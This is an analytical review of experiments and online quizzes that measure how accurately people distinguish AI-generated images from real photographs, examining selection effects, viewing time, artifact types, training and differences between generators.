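Players scored higher on an earlier quiz than on either of these. Sightengine's *How well can humans spot AI images?* (2024) reports an average of 71% among more than 2,500 players, on 150 images of varied subjects. Half were photographs, and the rest came from generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, with prompts intended to mislead. The write-up says that 20% of images fooled most players but also that 90% received a majority of correct votes, which isn't entirely consistent.

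Sightengine sells detection software, so it has a commercial reason to stress how badly people do, and its article ends by recommending automated detection. Microsoft's team was also developing a detector. Yet Sightengine's players had the best average of the three.

| Quiz | Date of games | AI images | Correct on photographs | Correct on AI images | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
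| Sightengine | From March 2024 | Varied subjects, misleading prompts | 68% | 73% | 71% | 1.08 |
| Roca and colleagues | August 2024 | Varied subjects, easy and hard | About 60% | 63% | 62% | About 0.6 |
| Pavão | 2025 | Portraits, most realistic results only | 56% | 52% | 54% | 0.19 |

(The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.)

The average scores fall steadily by date. But the choice of pictures is a likelier cause of the nine-point gap between the first two quizzes than technical progress, because both ran at about the same time and used some of the same families of generator. More than 90% of players spotted each of 20 of Sightengine's 75 AI images, including gladiators in the middle of New York, which 97% recognised as AI. Microsoft's pool included inpaintings and GAN faces, which players usually missed.

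Pavão's quiz used a newer generator than Microsoft's, but it also showed only portraits instead of varied subjects, and only hard images instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. Other quizzes don't fit the sequence. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports that players of the quiz run by Kamali and colleagues at Northwestern University were right on about five images in six.

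### Who plays and who finishes

Like Pavão's quiz, two others drew unusual groups. Sightengine recruited visitors to the website of a company that moderates online content, and Microsoft drew people through a campaign about AI literacy. Volunteers like these may know more than average about AI-generated images, and they may approach the task differently from paid participants. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* describes a comparison in which paid participants did better on a question that checked whether they were paying attention, but volunteers spent longer reading the text that contained it.

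Microsoft also tested people who had not chosen to take the quiz. Its *Global Online Safety Survey* (2025) showed nine images to 14,800 people aged 13 to 64 in 15 countries, in the middle of a questionnaire about online risks. The survey ran from 19 July to 9 August 2024, which includes the week Roca and colleagues analysed. The images came from the "Real or Not" quiz, according to Microsoft's *Safer Internet Day 2025* (2025). Respondents answered correctly 38% of the time.

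Like the scores on White StyleGAN2 faces, this score is too far below 50% to come from guessing, so the nine images must have misled people. On average, respondents labeled the five AI-generated pictures as AI 35% of the time and the four photographs as AI 58% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.6. The same quiz can therefore average well above or well below chance, depending on which pictures people see. The survey can't show how much self-selection matters, because both the people and the pictures were different.

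Before the test, 46% of the survey's respondents agreed that they could tell real images from AI-generated ones, and after it 73% said it was hard. Microsoft (2026) reports that only 25% of respondents to the following year's survey believed they could identify deepfakes. This drop in confidence does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell.

Players also decide when to stop. *Attrition from Web-Based Cognitive Testing* points out that people can leave an online study just by closing the browser window. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019) describes an early open website where visitors guessed which of two pictures had something removed. The median visitor made eight guesses, but a quarter made three or fewer and another quarter made 18 or more.

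Accuracy on that site rose with the number of pictures people had seen. In an open quiz, this may happen because players learn or because weaker players quit sooner. Researchers can tell the two apart only by following the same players from their first guess onwards.

Roca and colleagues and Pavão both used only finished games. This gives every game the same length, but it excludes everyone who gave up. If people who found the task hard were more likely to leave, the published averages are too high. The error is probably modest. Studies in the volunteer laboratory mentioned above lose 22.5% of participants on average. If Microsoft's quiz lost the same share, and all of those people would have guessed at random, the average for everyone who started would be about 59% instead of 62%.

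### An announced game with many AI images

People who take a quiz called "Real or Not" know that some of the pictures are AI-generated and look at each one with that in mind. Pavão notes that people on social media often look at an image for only a fraction of a second and without particular suspicion. Their accuracy there would probably be lower than in the quiz.

The mix of images is also unusual. AI-generated pictures made up about half of what players saw in two of these quizzes and two thirds in Microsoft's. If they made up 5% of the images in someone's feed, and she judged images with the same error rates as Microsoft's players, then out of 1,000 images she would label about 31 of the 50 AI-generated images and 380 of the 950 photographs as AI. About 12 in 13 of the images she labeled as AI would be photographs.

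In daily life, a quiz-taker would presumably become less suspicious after seeing so many ordinary photographs. She would then mistake fewer photographs for AI images, but also miss more of the AI images. Quiz error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often people make either mistake outside the quiz.

### Ranking the images

Fifteen answers are weak evidence of one player's skill. GeekWire's reporter took Microsoft's quiz several times and scored at best ten out of 15 (67%). Random guessing would produce a score of ten or higher in about 15% of games. A television reporter scored three out of 12 on another quiz, according to CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?*. Random guessing would produce a score of three or lower about 7% of the time.

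Quizzes provide much better evidence about individual images. Because the site chooses images at random, a similar mix of players sees each one. Anything unusual about those players affects every image's score, so comparisons between images remain fair, at least for that kind of audience. The large quizzes also collect many answers for each image. Images in Microsoft's pool received around 270 each, enough to estimate an image's success rate to within about six percentage points. With Pavão's 39 answers per image, the margin is about 16 points. Even 270 answers are too few to rank images with similar scores reliably, but they are enough to clearly identify the easiest and hardest ones.

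The three hardest images in Microsoft's quiz were photographs from the United States National Archives. They were the only images, out of more than 1,000, with a success rate below 20%. TechSpot gives their success rates as 12%, 14% and 18%, and describes them as military scenes with unusual lighting and colours. The hardest shows American troops in Afghanistan and a helicopter whose rotor blades were frozen by a fast shutter. The two hardest diffusion images had success rates of 21% and 23%. Amazon's Titan generated both from a text prompt and a guide picture.

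Sightengine found a similar pattern. Players readily accepted a dark, badly framed photograph of tourists on a bus as real, but many mistook a professional photograph of a park bench in autumn for an AI image. The AI image that fooled the most people was a grainy picture of a woman lying in the grass, with the grain specified in the prompt. Only 28% labelled it correctly.

In both quizzes, players seem to have treated professional polish as a sign of AI and clumsy composition as a sign of a real photograph. That rule works on AI images in a generator's default style, but it fails on photographs by skilled photographers and on AI images prompted to look amateurish.

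## Randomised tests of viewing time, scene type and image selection

Slower answers in Pavão's quiz were more often correct, but players chose how long to look. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random. Their experiment, like the quizzes, ran on a public website, and it collected 749,828 judgments from 50,444 people in 2024. In the main phase, from February to June, players saw 450 AI-generated images and 149 photographs. In a second phase, from June to August, they saw the same photographs with 482 new AI images that nobody had selected for realism.

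Players judged one picture at a time and learned after each answer whether they were right. Most judged at least seven, three quarters judged 16 or fewer, and one judged 502. As an attention check, the researchers excluded anyone who failed to recognise an obviously artificial picture. They didn't ask for ages or other personal details, so they could compare images and viewing times but not groups of people.

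### How the team made the images

The team first collected photographs from the web and checked the date, photographer and publisher of each one. They then wrote prompts for similar scenes. A typical prompt described a person, an action, a setting and clothes, followed by the look of the picture, including the camera or film. One series of prompts began with a request for just a portrait of Barack Obama and ended with a request for him smiling in the Oval Office in a suit and tie, on grainy Kodak film.

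Midjourney made 207 of the final images, Adobe Firefly made 133, and Stable Diffusion made the other 110. The team put more work into the Stable Diffusion images than most casual users would. They used one add-on to control people's poses and others to add imperfections such as wrinkles. They also ran software that detected and regenerated the faces and hands in finished pictures.

This produced more than 3,000 images. The researchers wanted difficult cases for studying subtle artifacts, so they kept 450, choosing images they did not immediately recognise as AI-generated. The choice of generator had little effect on accuracy by comparison. Portraits give the fairest test of this because Stable Diffusion struggled with groups. On portraits, players were right 76% of the time for Midjourney, 74% for Stable Diffusion and 73% for Firefly.

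### Viewing time

Players could look at their first five images for as long as they liked. For each later image, the site randomly set a time limit of one, five, ten or 20 seconds, or no limit. Players saw the limit, then clicked a button to reveal the image and start the countdown. Because the limit changed from image to image, the same people judged the same kinds of image under every condition, so differences in skill or motivation can't explain the results.

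| Viewing time | Correct on AI images | Correct on photographs | AI images reported as "below random chance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | About 77% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | About 77% | 17% |
| Unlimited | About 82% | About 77% | 17% |

Players reached a d′ of about 1.2 with one second of viewing, which was most of what they ever achieved. It rose to about 1.5 with five seconds and about 1.65 with 20. Beyond five seconds, accuracy on AI images kept rising while accuracy on photographs stayed level. If longer viewing had simply made players more suspicious of every picture, they would also have mistaken more photographs for AI images.

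Given more time, most players correctly identified some images that most had got wrong with less. For example, 27% of players recognised one AI image when they had one second to look at it, and 70% did when they had 20 seconds. The extra time presumably lets people check objects and details away from the main subject, so it may help less with a close-up of a face. Ivory and colleagues showed every Firefly face for the same length of time, so their test can't show whether this is true.

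The timed version of HYPE offers a rough comparison with older images. Zhou and colleagues found that viewers needed 363 milliseconds of exposure to judge StyleGAN faces with about 75% accuracy. Players in the 2024 experiment needed more than a second to reach the same accuracy. The diffusion images may have been harder to judge, but the HYPE viewers had also passed an entrance test.

The last column of the table is harder to interpret. If players had scored below 50% on 43% of the AI images at one second, they would have needed to average about 89% on the rest to reach 72% overall. The 17% figure has a similar problem. Another version of the paper, *Characterizing Photorealism in AI-Generated Images* (2025), shows that accuracy was below 56% on the hardest tenth of all the images, or about 60 images. Even if all of these were AI-generated, they would make up only 13% of the AI images.

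Elsewhere in the paper, Kamali and colleagues describe the 17% as images that people misclassified at rates "consistent with random guessing", which is probably more accurate. That description would include images that people classified correctly somewhat more than 50% of the time, but with too few answers to rule out guessing. The fall from 43% to 17% still suggests that more time helped with difficult images, but it doesn't mean that 17% of the images fooled most people.

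Kellogg Insight's statement that people could tell real from fake in about five of every six images probably comes from the same count. If people did no better than chance on 17% of images, they did better than chance on the other 83%, or about five in six, but their answers were right only about three quarters of the time.

### Early answers and excluded images

On average, players answered "AI" 63% of the time at first, but less often after a few images. The starting figure is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of images. Until May, the site did not balance photographs and AI images, and three quarters of its pool was AI-generated. If every image in that pool had been equally likely to appear, players with the average hit and false alarm rates would have answered "AI" about 63% of the time without favouring either answer. But the mix alone wouldn't explain why the figure fell so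 soon, so players probably started out too suspicious and the feedback corrected them.

This also helps explain why accuracy on photographs was 74% overall but about 77% in the timed trials of five seconds or more. The overall figure includes each player's first five images, when players were most suspicious. Many players still got at least nine of their first ten images right.

The overall averages also leave out the images that more than 90% of players judged correctly, because Kamali and colleagues wanted to study images about which there was some doubt. This removed 68 AI images but only four photographs. They kept the images that most players got wrong.

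Players identified each of the 68 AI images correctly 90% to 100% of the time, so putting these images back would raise the average accuracy for AI images from 76% to between 78% and 80%. The average for photographs would rise by only about half a point. The published averages therefore understate how much better players were at catching AI images than at recognising photographs.

(The researchers also removed the 2% of answers for which players said they had seen the image before. Most of these concerned photographs, above all a portrait of Martin Luther King Jr.)

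### Rerunning the prompts

The second phase tested how much the team's own selection had lowered the scores. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers sorted the AI images from the main phase by accuracy into bands ten percentage points wide, and drew 39 images at random from across the bands.
2. They ran the prompt for each image again at least 11 times, in the same generator and with the same Stable Diffusion add-ons.
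3. They kept all 482 results, good or bad, and put them on the site with the 149 photographs.
4. They compared players' accuracy on each original image with their accuracy on the new images from the same prompt.

In one case, 37% of players had recognised the original as AI-generated. Of the twelve new versions, players recognised the most convincing 42% of the time, the middle one 59% of the time and the least convincing 83% of the time.

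The selected images were harder to recognise than 408 of the 482 unselected ones, or just under 85%. If selection had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. In 18 of the 39 cases, the selected image was harder to recognise than every new version. Chance would produce about three such cases, since each selected image was compared with about 12 others.

The size of the gap depended on how hard the original was:

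| Accuracy on the original image | How much higher accuracy was on unselected versions |
|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 points |
| 50–60% | 23 points |
| 60–70% | 11 points |
| 70–80% | 8 points |
| Over 80% | 4 points |

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the researchers had picked the original images at random. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high mark on a midterm test. Her final exam mark will probably be less extreme, although she hasn't become less able, because some of the first mark was luck. Similarly, an AI image that fools most people is usually a lucky result for its prompt, and running the prompt again will tend to produce a more ordinary one.

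The danger is greatest when researchers choose cases by their scores, as Kamali and colleagues did here. *Regressive research* describes the extreme case, in which the score used for selection is pure chance. People chosen for a low score would then be average on any other measure. The scores in this experiment were far more reliable, since each image in the main phase received about 900 answers. Chance mostly affected which images the generator produced.

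But regression to the mean should also have made the new versions harder to spot when nearly everyone had recognised the original, since such originals would have been unlucky results. Those new versions were instead four points easier to spot, so selection must have had an effect of its own.

One way to estimate the effect is to look at images of average difficulty, which were neither especially lucky nor unlucky. The 450 AI images scored about 79% on average, and the gap around that score was four to eight points. Weighting the gaps by the number of images in each score range gives a similar answer. More than half of the images scored 80% or higher, where the gap was four points. The gaps for the rest averaged at least eight points and probably less than 18, so the average gap for the whole set was between six and 11 points. An effect of about seven points is consistent with both estimates.

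The table applies these corrections to the headline score, assuming equal numbers of AI images and photographs.

| AI images in the test | Correct on AI images | Correct on photographs | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, easiest removed (as published) | 76% | 74% | 75% | 1.35 |
| Selected, easiest included | About 79% | About 74% | About 77% | About 1.5 |
| Unselected | About 86% | About 74% | About 80% | About 1.7 |

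The result in the last row is uncertain, partly because different players judged the original and new images. If the players in the second phase were better at the task, the comparison exaggerates the effect of selection. Both groups judged the same 149 photographs, so comparing their scores on those would be one way to check for this.

Repetition may also have helped the later players, who gave about 22 answers each on average. If half of those answers were about AI images, and the images were spread evenly over 39 prompts, a typical player had about an 80% chance of seeing two or more pictures from the same prompt. Two nearly identical scenes are a strong hint that at least one is artificial. Pavão mentions a similar weakness in a quiz that paired each photograph with an AI image of the same scene.

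However, even the unselected images came from successful prompts. The researchers had discarded at least 2,500 images, and any prompt that never produced a convincing one could not be among the 39. The average image from all the prompts they tried was probably easier to recognise as AI-generated than the 482 images in this test.

The prompt affected how easily people could tell that an image was fake. Accuracy on an original image correlated at 0.53 with average accuracy on new versions from the same prompt. A prompt for a faculty portrait of a blond American woman repeatedly produced convincing pictures, while one for a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers repeatedly produced obvious fakes.

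Selection seemed to matter less for Midjourney (about eight points) than for Stable Diffusion (17) or Firefly (19). But with 39 prompts divided among three generators, a few unusual images could account for the difference. Kamali and colleagues conclude that the need to choose images by hand limits how fast anyone can produce convincing fakes.

### Portraits and groups

The researchers sorted their images into four types: portraits, full-length pictures of one person, posed groups and candid groups. They argue that people should find complicated scenes easier to judge because these give a generator more chances to make a mistake. The averages only partly support this. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). It shows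 how accurately 32 American intelligence analysts judged 97 pictures from the same pool before training.

| Scene | Players, AI images | Players, photographs | Players, d′ | Analysts, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 | 69.3% |
| Full-length | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 | 64.6% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 | 74.0% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 | 75.6% |

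(The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.)

Players recognised AI-generated candid groups only 0.7 points more often than portraits. Kamali and colleagues class candid groups as the most complex, so they would have the highest scores if complexity steadily helped. The published margins of error, mostly half a point or less, are based on the number of answers. For a claim about portraits and groups in general, margins of two to four points would be more realistic. With margins that wide, the 0.7-point difference is not evidence that groups are easier to recognise, and the 4.5-point gap between portraits and full-length pictures is borderline.

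The players found full-length pictures the easiest AI images to judge, but the analysts found them the hardest pictures overall. With 32 people and about 25 pictures of each type, the analysts' ranking may be due to chance, and the players' ranking may be too. Portraits aren't always hard to judge. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports high average accuracy on portraits from generators available in July 2025.

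The players' averages may understate how much easier it is to detect AI-generated images of complex scenes, for two reasons. First, the team kept only images that passed the same first-glance test and had particular trouble making pictures other than portraits without noticeable artifacts, so the group scenes it kept were probably unusually successful. Second, the exclusion of easy images then removed some of the most obvious failures among those scenes.

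The hardest pictures support the paper's argument better than the averages do. Sixteen percent of AI-generated portraits were in the most difficult tenth of images, compared with 3% of posed groups. A close-up against a blurred background can contain almost nothing for a viewer to check, unlike most pictures of groups.

Portraits were also the hardest photographs to recognise as real, which a generator's mistakes can't explain. Kamali and colleagues point out that many real portraits are retouched, which gives them the smoothness that people associate with AI.

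### Five classes of artifact

Kamali and colleagues divide the flaws in AI images into five classes. To find out how common each class was, four of the researchers examined the 218 AI images that players identified with less than 80% accuracy and noted every artifact they could see. Colleagues then reviewed the notes. The team also used a language model, GPT-3.5, to sort 34,675 comments in which players explained why they thought an image was AI-generated.

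| Class | Example | Share of the 218 images | Accuracy on images with this artifact | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | A woman with an abnormally long neck | 51% | 65.0% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy or glossy skin | 39% | 64.9% | 30% |
| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | 59% | 64.1% | 21% |
| Violations of physics | Shadows that fall in inconsistent directions | 9% | Not reported | 15% |
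| Sociocultural | Two Japanese businessmen hugging at work | 6% | Not reported | 4% |

(An image or a comment can belong to more than one class.)

The averages for the three common classes are less than a point apart. They are also low because the analysis left out every image that more than 80% of players recognised. Kellogg Insight quotes Kamali as saying that anatomical errors were the easiest to spot. That may well be true despite the close averages, because the obvious cases, such as badly deformed fingers, would mostly be among the images left out.

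Players' accuracy was between 40% and 60% on about a third of the images with functional artifacts, compared with just over a fifth of those with anatomical artifacts and a similar share of those with stylistic artifacts. Players recognised 55% of the images with functional artifacts after one second, and this improved by 18% with unlimited time, compared with 11% for the other two classes. A slack guitar string or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket is easy to miss, because it is often away from the main subject and the viewer has to know how the object should look.

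Players rarely mentioned functional artifacts in their comments, although these were the most common kind in the difficult images. They may have concentrated on bodies and overlooked objects, but the two columns also cover different sets of images. Players could comment on any image, including easy ones with glaring anatomical errors, while the researchers looked for artifacts only in the difficult ones. This difference alone could make anatomy more prominent in the comments.

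The number of artifacts also does not determine how easy an AI-generated image is to recognise. In one picture the researchers found a malformed hand, an implausible table, odd wall panels and an unnaturally soft face, yet only 38% of players identified it as AI-generated. Another had a single stylistic fault, a cinematic look across the whole scene, and 73% identified it.

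## Whether newer image generators are harder to spot

Players in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues found images from Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly about equally hard to spot, but all three generators dated from the same period, so the result doesn't show whether newer ones are harder. Two results from late 2026 on that question seem to conflict. Das, writing for the research group Epoch AI in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time.

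Guo and colleagues tested people on faces from five generators, and those from the oldest, StyleGAN2 (2020), were the hardest to spot. Without training, people judged single images correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, compared with 89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and 78% for the image tool in GPT-5 (2025).

Early Midjourney and StyleGAN2 are very different starting points, which explains part of the conflict. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its images belong to the period for which Das gives 54%, far below 78%.

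### Hit rate or accuracy

Das describes 54% as "close to chance", which is correct if the figure is accuracy on an even mix of photographs and AI-generated images. But as worded, it is the share of AI-generated images that people identify. This hit rate means little without the false alarm rate.

The literature review in *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) describes an earlier test in which Pocol and colleagues (2024) showed 260 people ten photographs and ten images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. Participants identified 52.6% of the AI-generated images and called only 31.5% of the photographs AI. Their accuracy was therefore 61% and their d′ about 0.55, which is better than the hit rate alone would suggest. Similarly, a hit rate of 54% would mean a d′ of 0.2 if people called 46% of photographs AI, but 1.1 if they called only 15% of them AI.

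The fall from 71% to 54% is easier to interpret than the 54% itself. If the figures are hit rates, and people judged old and new AI-generated images in the same session, mixed with the same photographs, then a single false alarm rate applies to both. That rate cancels out of the comparison, so d′ fell by z(71%) − z(54%), or about 0.45. If the figures are instead accuracies from unbiased viewers, d′ fell from 1.1 to 0.2. The recent images were harder to spot on either reading, but a hit rate alone would not show that people were close to guessing.

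### Older generators that people could not spot

Large surveys had already found chance-level scores with much older generators. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2024) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China on several kinds of media. Högemann and colleagues report that these participants' accuracy on images was slightly below 50%. The AI-generated images were StyleGAN2 faces.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,276 people and found an accuracy of 49.4% on images. It used five generators from 2019 to 2022, including three versions of StyleGAN. Guo and colleagues point out that the study did not report results for each generator, so high accuracy on some may have offset low accuracy on others.

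Both scores are lower than the 54% that Das gives for models released since 2025. Scores therefore fall steeply if the comparison starts with early Midjourney, but not at all if it starts with StyleGAN2. This is probably because StyleGAN2 was already very good at one narrow kind of picture, faces, by 2020. General-purpose generators, which have to draw whatever a prompt describes, started later and from a lower standard. If so, faces from specialised generators have been hard to spot for years, and other AI-generated pictures have been catching up. This is an inference, because none of these surveys followed both kinds of generator over time.

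Results vary widely even for a single generator. Guo and colleagues list earlier tests of StyleGAN2 faces in which untrained participants averaged between 44.2% and 59.7% accuracy. That 15.5-point spread is nearly as large as the 17-point fall that Das reports, and it must come from differences in the faces, photographs, participants and procedures.

### Surveys repeated with new pictures

The market research firm Conjointly has surveyed consumers on this question three times. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* (Lee, 2025) describes the latest survey, in which 301 US adults judged six photographs and six AI-generated images. The AI images came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and each had a similar subject to one of the photographs.

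| Survey | Correct on AI images | Correct on photographs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 56% | 57% | 0.33 |
| October 2024 | 48% | 51% | −0.03 |
| September 2025 | 52% | 49% | 0.03 |

(The d′ values are calculated from the group averages.)

Lee attributes the lower scores since 2023 to improvements in image generation. The scores fit that explanation, although the whole decline had happened by October 2024. The small number of images weakens the evidence. In the 2025 survey, success rates on individual images ranged from 35% to 74% for the AI-generated images and from 31% to 69% for the photographs. With so much variation, the choice of six images would typically shift an average by about six points either way, and the difference between two surveys by eight or nine. No change in the table is larger than eight points.

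One pair of images lowered overall accuracy in the 2025 test from about 54% to 51%. Participants thought a photograph of a crew on a Venetian canal was AI-generated 69% of the time, but thought so of its AI-generated counterpart only 35% of the time. The subject of a picture seems to have mattered more than its origin. Participants judged both images of an Italian lakeside town to be AI-generated about 70% of the time, and both iguana images less than half the time.

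Other recent reports of difficulty offer even weaker evidence. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?*, Furze (2026) bets that the average viewer can no longer reliably tell real pictures from fakes. Of the hundreds of thousands of people who have tried Furze's online game, only "a rare few" have scored ten out of ten. But a player with a 71% chance of being right on each picture would get a perfect score in only about 3% of games, so rare perfect scores don't show people are guessing.

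The Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026 showed participants two stock headshots and two made by Nano Banana 2.0. The Nation (2026) reports that 80% of those aged 18 to 34 could identify the AI images "only 50 percent of the time". If that means they recognised at most one of the two, 75% of people would have done the same by tossing a coin for each image.

### Pictures without people

Most research on the question uses faces, so Högemann and colleagues chose landscapes, buildings and interiors. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults each judged 50 pictures. Half were photographs from the free stock-photo sites Unsplash and Pixabay. For the other half, the team selected five images from each of the five highest-ranked generators in GenAI Arena, a public comparison of openly available models.

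Participants identified 68% of the AI-generated images and 59% of the photographs, for a d′ of about 0.7. Their overall accuracy was 63.7%. (The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for AI-generated images, which shows how easily the two measures get mixed up.)

Participants recognised 87% of the images from Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, and the other three generators averaged about 75%. Participants also called 41% of the real photographs AI, so they judged FLUX.1-dev's images to be real more often than they did the photographs. They tended to be more confident about the FLUX.1-dev images they got wrong than about those they got right. Viewers in the laboratory had also judged White StyleGAN2 faces to be real more often than real ones.

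Better generators may be harder to spot. The estimated order of difficulty matches the order in GenAI Arena, with FLUX.1-dev at the top and Kolors in fifth place. But only FLUX.1-dev stood out from the others, and its gap over the second hardest, Playground v2.5, might be due to chance. A generator's rank also doesn't show how new it is, and Högemann and colleagues did not test whether release date mattered. Participants found images from FLUX.1-schnell much easier to spot than those from FLUX.1-dev, though the same company made both.

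With five images per generator, one or two unusually good pictures can change the result. The team calculated that its 5,200 judgments contained about as much information as 197 independent ones, because answers depended so heavily on the image. The finding that people mistook these five FLUX.1-dev pictures for photographs is solid, but people might judge five others from the same generator differently.

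### Five generators, one kind of picture

Guo and colleagues kept more things constant. They recruited 524 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a website for online studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of five generators. All the AI-generated images were faces, all the photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, and every picture measured 1,024 pixels square.

Three of the generators were GANs: StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and the more recent GRAM-HD. The team ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 on its own computers and used GPT-5 through the ordinary ChatGPT website. Before receiving any training, participants answered ten single-image questions and ten side-by-side questions.

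| Generator | Year | Single image | Side by side | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | 62% | 0.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | 67% | 0.8 |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | 79% | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | 95% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78% | 85% | 1.6 |

(The percentages combine the two training groups for each generator. The d′ values are calculated from single-image accuracy and assume no bias.)

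Both formats rank the generators in the same order, but that order does not match their release dates. Comparing only StyleGAN2 with GPT-5 would suggest that AI-generated faces had become much easier to spot, while comparing only Stable Diffusion 3.5 with GPT-5 would suggest they had become harder. The result of a two-point comparison such as Das's therefore depends on which generators represent the old and the new.

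The percentages are approximate. Before any training, the two groups assigned to GPT-5 differed by seven points on single images, presumably by chance. Each person also saw only about 15 faces from the generator at this stage. Still, the gap of more than 30 points between StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is far too large to be explained by differences between people.

The high score on GPT-5's images has some independent support, since adults did about as well on ChatGPT-4o's images in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues. But neither experiment covers the newest generators. GPT-5 was more than a year old when Guo and colleagues published their results in October 2026.

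### Local faults and overall polish

Guo and colleagues examined 100 images from each generator and 500 photographs for signs that a face was generated. The GAN faces had many local faults. For example, more than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, and hair often merged with skin. The 100 GPT-5 faces had no mismatched earrings and no faulty teeth, eyes, ears, glasses or clothes.

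GPT-5's faces were nevertheless much easier to recognise. More than half of the faces from each of GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had an overly perfect style, while none of the GAN faces did. Guo and colleagues conclude that untrained viewers notice a polished look but tend to miss small faults. One fault in StyleGAN3 faces, a pattern of tiny ovals and diamonds in the skin, is hard to see without magnification.

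The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only five generators, which also differ in other ways. Each annotator labelled faces from just one generator, so a strict annotator could make that generator look worse than the others, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels. A better test would compare faces from the same generator. If people recognise GPT-5's faces by their polish, they should spot its more idealised faces more easily than its plainer ones.

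### Training for one generator or for all five

After the first test, participants watched a video about artifacts and answered practice questions with explanations. Some received general training, with a five-minute video and ten questions covering all five generators. The others received training on only the generator used in their test, with a video of one to three minutes and five questions. Everyone then took a second test with new images.

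| Generator | General, single image | Specific, single image | General, side by side | Specific, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | +11.1 | +10.4 | +12.1 | +12.6 |
| StyleGAN3 | +6.7 | +14.1 | +14.1 | +22.8 |
| GRAM-HD | +4.5 | +13.3 | +7.6 | +15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −6.8 | +8.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 | +11.9 | +4.5 | +7.0 |

(Change in accuracy, in percentage points.)

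Most surprisingly, accuracy fell by 6.8 points in the Stable Diffusion 3.5 group after general training. People in this group had already recognised more than 90% of the generated faces, so they had little room to improve there, but their accuracy on photographs dropped. If they still recognised 90% of the fakes afterwards, they must have been mistaking more than a quarter of the photographs for AI images.

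General training probably made these people more suspicious without making them worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Their side-by-side accuracy, which response bias doesn't affect, stayed at about 93%. The general video taught them to look for faults such as mismatched earrings and odd backgrounds, which real snapshots can also seem to have. Accuracy on photographs also fell after general training in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups, but not reliably in any group given specific training.

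The experiment had no group without training, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from easier images in the second test. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of training, because both groups for each generator saw images from the same set. On single images, specific training was reliably better for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, but for the GANs the differences could be due to chance.

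Training on one generator's faces is also hard to use outside an experiment, because people who see a suspicious portrait rarely know which generator might have made it. Guo and colleagues did not test whether people trained on one generator got better at spotting faces from another.

Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the second test without rewatching the videos, then judged 20 new images one at a time. Average accuracy on the repeated test changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 points across the 20 combinations of generator, training and format, and none of the declines was statistically significant. Scores on the new images showed a similar pattern, so people were probably not just remembering the old ones.

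This is good evidence that the benefits did not vanish, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline. Each combination of generator and training type had only about 34 people, too few for even a 7.3-point fall to be statistically significant. The largest rise was for Stable Diffusion 3.5 after general training, from 79.8% to 86.2% on single images. This would be expected if the extra suspicion had worn off, but it could also be chance.

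### The choice of photographs

The choice of real photographs may explain why people recognised GPT-5's faces so often, when 54% is typical for models released since 2025. The real portraits in this experiment came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection used to train StyleGAN2, so StyleGAN2's faces share their framing and casual look. GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 worked from written prompts and produced pictures in a different, studio style. A viewer could tell these pictures from Flickr snapshots by style alone, without finding anything wrong with the face.

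Guo and colleagues did not vary the photographs, so the effect on people's scores is an inference, but results from other tests make it more likely. Participants in the test by Högemann and colleagues called 41% of the stock photographs AI, and people often mistook professional photographs for AI images in the quizzes by Microsoft and Sightengine. A GPT-5 portrait might therefore be harder to spot among stock headshots than among snapshots.

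The photographs can't explain the whole pattern, however. StyleGAN3 is a direct successor to StyleGAN2 and makes the same kind of portrait, yet people recognised its faces as AI-generated more often. Faces from GRAM-HD, another GAN, were even easier to spot.

Researchers could easily test this explanation by showing two groups the same GPT-5 faces, mixed with Flickr snapshots for one group and studio portraits for the other. If accuracy in the second group fell to about 54%, the choice of photographs would account for most of the conflict.

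### Prompts and selection

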